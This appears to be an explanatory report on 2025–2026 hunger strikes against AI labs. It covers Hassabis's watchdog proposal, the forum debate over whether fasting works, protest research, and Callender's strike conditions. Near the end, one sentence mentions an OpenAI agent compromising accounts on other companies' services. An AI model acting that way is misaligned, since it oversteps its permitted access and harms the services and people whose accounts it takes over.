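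This is much more serious advocacy than "I think so". Hassabis told Axios that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year. This is closer to Samin's recommendation of going to the government than to what Trazzi had asked for.

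Press summaries made the plan sound a little firmer than it was. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that companies would share their models 30 days before launch, but Hassabis's phrase was "up to 30 days", so a company that shared a model the day before release would also comply. The plan has a bigger gap for anyone who shares Trazzi's main fear, because the standards body might never see a model that a company kept for its own AI research.

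The essay took months to prepare, so the July march can't have prompted it. The hunger strike remains a possible cause, but Hassabis gave Axios other reasons. He described recent AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots" and said the administration's sudden clampdown on Anthropic's most powerful models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

He had also become more certain that AGI was close. In the Bloomberg interview he had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% and called Musk's talk of a singularity, a point at which AI progress escapes human control or understanding, very premature. In July 2026 he wrote that people would one day look back and see that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". In 2022 he had said that the approach to AGI might be the time to pause. By July 2026 he evidently thought that time was near, and he asked for a standards body with the option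 of a slowdown. This is probably the best evidence of how he would have answered the letter.

### Who could make the pledge now

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took charge of the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis became chairman, which had not traditionally been a separate job at DeepMind, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

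Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cited two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said the handover had been at least a year in the making. They said he had been passing the daily running of the Gemini models to Kavukcuoglu and that nobody had forced him out. If so, Hassabis was already giving up day-to-day control of the models when Trazzi and Sheremet sat outside DeepMind and asked him to promise to halt them.

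Hassabis still had the title then and could have made the statement the strikers wanted. As chairman he can say what he favours, and in September he publicly agreed with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, the Associated Press reported. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes Amodei's idea as slowing the release of frontier models without fully pausing development. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was more guarded than Hassabis, calling the idea worth considering and saying that people still had to discuss how to carry it out.

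A pledge to halt work at DeepMind would now have to come from Kavukcuoglu, who runs that work, and almost certainly also from Pichai, his boss. During the 2025 strike, Hassabis could have announced a pledge on his own authority, but he probably would have needed Pichai's agreement to keep it. DeepMind had once been a research lab with little pressure to earn money for Google, but by the time of Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, it was central to remaking Google's main products, so a halt would have affected Google's whole business.

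## The dispute over the hunger strike as a tactic

Much of the criticism of the strikers came from people who shared their fears. During the fast, users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, argued about whether a hunger strike could help slow AI. Several critics also said they admired the strikers' courage.

### Samin's test

Samin wrote that hunger strikes can be "incredibly powerful" when there is a just demand, a target who must either give in or look like a villain, a wise strategy, and a group of supporters. He thought the strikes in San Francisco and London fell short. He argued that a few outsiders refusing to eat would not realistically make AI companies grant such demands, and that the public did not yet see a halt to AI as a cause worth starving for. He had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and came away thinking that Reichstadter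 had no reasonable theory of how it would achieve its goal. Samin called this "vibe-protesting", choosing an action because it feels right in an emergency.

Researchers on nonviolent protest use the term "dilemma action" for a protest that puts its target in the position Samin described. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (2022) defines it as an action designed so that every response reflects badly on the opponent, who looks weak if he tolerates it and heavy-handed or absurd if he represses it. DeepMind did not face much of a dilemma, because the two men sitting outside its office were not blocking anything and it could leave them there without looking weak. Ignoring them would hurt the company only if the public blamed it for their hunger.

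Trazzi replied that Samin's comment mostly applied to Reichstadter's strike, and Samin agreed. Trazzi thought a company like DeepMind might grant his own request, and he denied having cast Hassabis as a villain. Samin answered that anyone who doesn't want to cast the target as a villain should not use a hunger strike. Another user asked whether every protest implies that its target is doing something wrong. Samin thought hunger strikes went further because they present the target as having decided to let someone suffer or die, while other protests can just attack a bad decision.

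One commenter did not object to casting AI executives as villains. The commenter thought they were chasing status and profit and believing whatever was comfortable instead of checking whether their companies were building something that would kill everyone. The commenter considered this less likely to be true of Hassabis and Amodei than of other chief executives, but still too likely to dismiss. Samin replied that a hunger strike gives the public very little evidence for any of this. He was probably right, since a passer-by who sees a man on hunger strike outside an office learns nothing about how carefully the chief executive has thought about risk.

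### Was the threat empty?

A commenter who had talked to Trazzi in person before the strike told him that the game theory didn't work. The commenter argued that DeepMind should ignore Trazzi if he was not willing to die, and should still ignore him if he did die, which would make the world worse because he could contribute more alive. The commenter did not expect Trazzi to starve himself to serious harm, and noted that Sheremet's limit of one to three weeks was clearly not a threat to die.

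It helps to write out the company's choice. Let *p* be the chance that a striker comes to serious harm, *D* the cost to the company of taking the blame, and *B* the cost of bad publicity from the protest itself. Let *C* be what the company loses by granting the demand, and *F* the cost of the further hunger strikes it would invite by giving in. A company that cared only about these costs would give in when

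*pD* + *B* > *C* + *F*.

In London *pD* was close to zero, as the commenter said. But bad publicity can be enough by itself if the demand is small, and one sentence from Hassabis would have been a much smaller concession than the halt Reichstadter wanted. This is the best argument for Trazzi's view that the criticism applied mostly to the other strike. The objection based on *F* is harder to answer, because DeepMind had a reason to refuse even a request it could grant without any loss if it expected the next striker to ask for more.

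The famous hunger strikes of the early twentieth century worked differently because the strikers were prisoners, and the authorities holding them would be blamed if they died. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, an Oxford research project, treats each strike as a series of moves in which either the prisoner or the authorities can back down. In the vast majority of cases, one side did. To avoid that blame, the British government passed the "Cat and Mouse" Act in 1913, which let it release starving prisoners and re-arrest them once they had recovered. DeepMind wasn't holding Trazzi and Sheremet, who could go home and eat whenever they chose.

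### The strike as a signal

Defenders answered that the fasts did not depend on a threat of death. When Shadrach announced on LessWrong that he would not fast to death, one user asked what would then motivate decision-makers to act. Another replied that people who see someone suffering on purpose wonder why. This user wrote that the fast would not change any lab's policy by itself, but that it drew attention to the arguments and its hardship signaled that Shadrach deeply believed superintelligence would kill everyone. Shadrach added that he wanted to reach the general public as well as the labs.

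Going hungry for a week is good evidence of sincerity, because few people would do it for a belief they didn't hold. Some readers did doubt that warnings about AI were sincere. Futurism had written that talk of a race to AGI helps the companies keep their investors, but it is hard to suspect someone starving outside the companies' offices of that motive. Sincere people can still be wrong, though, and Samin objected that a hunger strike shows the public only that somebody is very scared, when they needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why.

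A user of the Effective Altruism Forum thought a hunger strike could work by coercing its target or by attracting public attention. The user ruled out coercion in Reichstadter's case and thought attention very unlikely, because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public issue and Anthropic was not even the best-known company involved. The user expected the fast to impress mostly people who already agreed, and suggested that it might partly serve to show loyalty to the movement's radical wing.

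The prediction about attention was too pessimistic, since several large outlets covered the strikes. Samin had set a higher bar, promising to change his mind somewhat if an article with a good message went viral in the United States. The Verge's feature came closest, but there is little sign that it spread far beyond people who follow technology news.

One LessWrong commenter thought attention was worth having as long as it was not totally hostile and the strikers weren't lying or breaking the law. The commenter came to agree more with Trazzi after hearing that Trazzi had talked to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, one of the company's leading researchers, who was "vaguely sympathetic". This was already a better result than the commenter had expected. Samin was less impressed, saying that some people at DeepMind were already extremely worried about AI and would naturally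 sympathise. He asked whether they would do anything differently, but acknowledged that the strike might prompt them to raise the subject with colleagues.

The same commenter suggested that if one chief executive responded to the strikers, the others would look bad for staying silent. Samin thought this could happen only indirectly, if a journalist told a second executive about the first one's answer and asked for his own. The organisers of the 2026 marches later used Hassabis's Davos answer in a similar way to press his rivals, but none of them made the pledge.

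### Imitation and harm

According to the commenter who had talked to Trazzi beforehand, his theory of change was basically that if he went on hunger strike, other people might too. He was right, as Reichstadter's fast had inspired his own and Sheremet then joined him.

Some critics opposed the strikes mainly for this reason. One replied that recruits unwilling to die would be no more effective than Trazzi, and that any who were willing would be at greater risk than he was. The sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post about it to the moderators so that fewer people would see it and copy him.

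Samin wrote that the movement did not need martyrs and that people who cared about AI risk could do much more if they ate, slept and thought well. A commenter objected that dying to make human extinction even slightly less likely would be worth it, and that people are entitled to take risks with their own lives. Samin accepted the principle, but thought people who believe they face such a choice are almost always mistaken. He wanted the community to assume that anyone planning to sacrifice their life had miscalculated. Another user favoured a firm moral rule against sacrificing one's life, because so many people have died uselessly for causes and because a suicidal person might use the argument as an excuse not to get help.

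The rule is the better policy. Nobody on either side explained how a striker's death would make an AI company stop, so they identified no benefit that could justify the risk. Trazzi's own case is a milder warning. He wrote during the strike that he thought it was relatively safe given how long it had lasted so far, but within days he stopped for medical reasons.

### Would it make the cause look extreme?

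Some critics feared the strikes would put people off. Samin expected them to marginalise the strikers' views, and the commenter who had questioned Trazzi's game theory thought they pulled public AI activism towards groups like Stop AI. A supporter replied that the danger of extinction had to enter the Overton window, the range of ideas the public treats as reasonable, and that hunger strikes could help. Samin objected that people also pay attention to "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots".

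Campaigners in other movements have had the same argument. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites the writer Anton Leicht, who fears that a popular movement would tie reasonable AI safety organisations to protesters whom the public sees as crackpots. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that a movement's radical members can raise the profile of an issue or tarnish the whole movement, especially if they turn violent. As an example of radicals raising an issue's profile, she cited Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its methods and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with massively raising the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

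A quiet fast is less likely than a roadblock to anger people, but it is also much easier to miss. AI activism suffered more damage from an incident in April 2026, when a man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, than from the hunger strike. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups came under scrutiny afterward. The man had posted on both groups' online forums, but the groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI also said it had removed Reichstadter and his co-founder in 2025. Goldman mentions the hunger strike only as part of Reichstadter's record of civil disobedience, and nothing connects it to the attack.

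### Why protest at the more careful companies?

Anthropic and DeepMind seemed odd targets to people who thought OpenAI more reckless. Hours before starting his own fast, Trazzi defended Reichstadter's choice of Anthropic on LessWrong. He thought OpenAI would have removed a striker sooner, because Stop AI had already caused trouble there. He also expected a striker to start more arguments inside Anthropic, because many of its employees cared about safety. He believed these employees and Amazon had been the two main sources of pressure on Anthropic over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He added that Amodei had talked publicly about the risks of AI and would look inconsistent if he treated a striker badly.

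Samin called these reasons obvious and superficial. They do identify a real advantage, since a protester is more likely to persuade staff who already half agree. But Trazzi also thought Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and he never got one at Anthropic. The choice of target also has a drawback when the demand is unconditional, as Reichstadter's was. If only companies that worry about safety respond to this kind of pressure, a successful strike will slow only those companies.

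### What research can add

One user posted on both forums that people were too quick to dismiss hunger strikes. He had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and put the chance that they work at about 90%. He is almost certainly Michael Dickens, whose *Do Protests Work?* (2025) reviews the same subject and gives the same figure. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and disclosed that he would prefer to find that protests work.

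Researchers cannot assign protests at random, so Dickens relied mainly on studies that use the weather instead. Unexpected rain keeps some protesters at home. If otherwise similar counties later vote differently depending on whether it rained on the day of the protest, the protest is a likely cause. Researchers can check this by testing rain on other dates, which should have no effect. The results below, from *Do Protests Work?*, compare places where the weather was good for protesting with places where it was bad.

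| Protest | Estimated effect | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.55 points | Good: rain on 627 other dates almost never had as large an effect |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.48 points | Fair: rain alone did not predict attendance, so the researchers combined several weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Environmental attitudes up 0.90 points | Good method, but this result is not clearly different from zero |
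| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Poor: rain in periods before the protests also seemed to matter |
| Violent civil rights protests, 1960s | Vote share among white voters down 5.56 points | Fair |

Dickens combined the first three studies and got an average gain of 1.59 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.48. When he added three imaginary studies with no effect, to allow for null results that researchers never published, the gain fell to 0.80 points and was barely statistically significant. The evidence is still better than many people assume. A LessWrong commenter who doubted that recent protests achieve anything had given the Women's March as an example.

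Very little of this evidence applies to the London hunger strike. The protests in the table were large, nationwide American ones that affected voters and public attitudes. At most two men fasted outside DeepMind at a time, and its chief executive is not elected by the public. Dickens wrote that hunger strikes were different enough to leave him "very uncertain" about them. He argued that people who are confidently wrong about marches should also be less confident about hunger strikes.

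In 2022, James Özden and Sam Glover published Social Change Lab's literature review, which covers a wider range of outcomes. They had strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects, and medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%. They had low confidence that protests can influence policy or change policymakers' beliefs. Dickens mostly agreed with these ratings, though he thought the review overstated several individual studies. A commenter on *Protest movements*, the group's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, withdrew some early criticisms after a clarification but still found its conclusions "overconfident given the methods". The strikers wanted to change one executive's mind, and the closest outcome in the review is change in policymakers' beliefs, which is among the outcomes with the least evidence.

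Laboratory experiments may be more relevant, because most people learned of the strike from the news. Dickens cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which found that people who read articles about nonviolent protests became more supportive of the cause. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. Reading about the London strike may have had a similar effect, but people who express support in an experiment may do nothing to act on it.

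*Starving for change* (2008) is the only one of these studies that compares hunger strikes across countries and decades. Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm collected reports of hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 in the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Keesing's, a news archive. They found that the strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful tactics against the state". The London strike was also small and brief, so those features alone did not mean it would fail.

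But newspapers are more likely to report a hunger strike that gets results, which makes the tactic look better than it is. The successful strikes were also against governments, which can free a prisoner or change a law, and which often hold the striker in custody. Scanlan and colleagues found that hunger strikes appeal to powerless people with few political openings and can mobilise third parties. The men in London had other ways to campaign, and Trazzi told Samin that he did not feel powerless. A hunger strike outside a company could still win over third parties, but that depends on the publicity the two sides were arguing about.

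### Trazzi's verdict

During the strike, Trazzi told Samin that he would be happy to discuss the results at the end of the year. Samin agreed and suggested that Trazzi post predictions in advance. Trazzi released his film on 8 January 2026 and, in a post, called it the best follow-up he could give Samin on why he had done the strike and "the main impact we had". He recalled that he had been pretty confident the strike would do more good than harm. He evidently still thought so, but he did not compare the outcome with any earlier predictions in the post.

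Mox, the San Francisco venue that hosted the premiere, claimed on its event page that the protest had "even forced a public response from Google DeepMind". That response was only the general statement to The Verge. Mox also advertised a question-and-answer session with Trazzi and Reichstadter on the page.

Samin and Trazzi do not seem to have held the public review they had discussed. The copy of Trazzi's post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments, so it contains no judgement from Samin after the event. The two may have talked privately.

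### Callender's strike in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He wanted the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system gets better at making the next. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) notes that Anthropic had recently told investors that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates.

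Callender published eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end his strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Four of them concern AI:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all its AI work and spends four-fifths or more of its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
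- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.

He would also stop if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set.

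These terms address some of the criticisms from 2025. Samin had complained that it was unclear what would make the earlier strikers stop, whereas Callender stated his conditions at the start. Like Trazzi, he included something the company could easily do, and Anthropic can add a warning without waiting for its rivals. TechSpot points out that Anthropic had already warned of the danger in the prospectus for its stock market listing. But a warning, like a pledge whose condition is never met, would not slow AI. Callender also wanted the warning to mention an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on other companies' services, and Anthropic may not want to advertise a rival's failure on its own products. If Anthropic agreed, he planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

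Callender was more open than Trazzi about using the company's reputation against it. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days. Samin thought a hunger strike always casts its target as the villain, and Callender was relying on that. His health limits weaken the threat, but they are the most sensible of his conditions.

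A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. Callender was still outside the building on 2 December, his tenth day, when Pho (2026) asked in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures.
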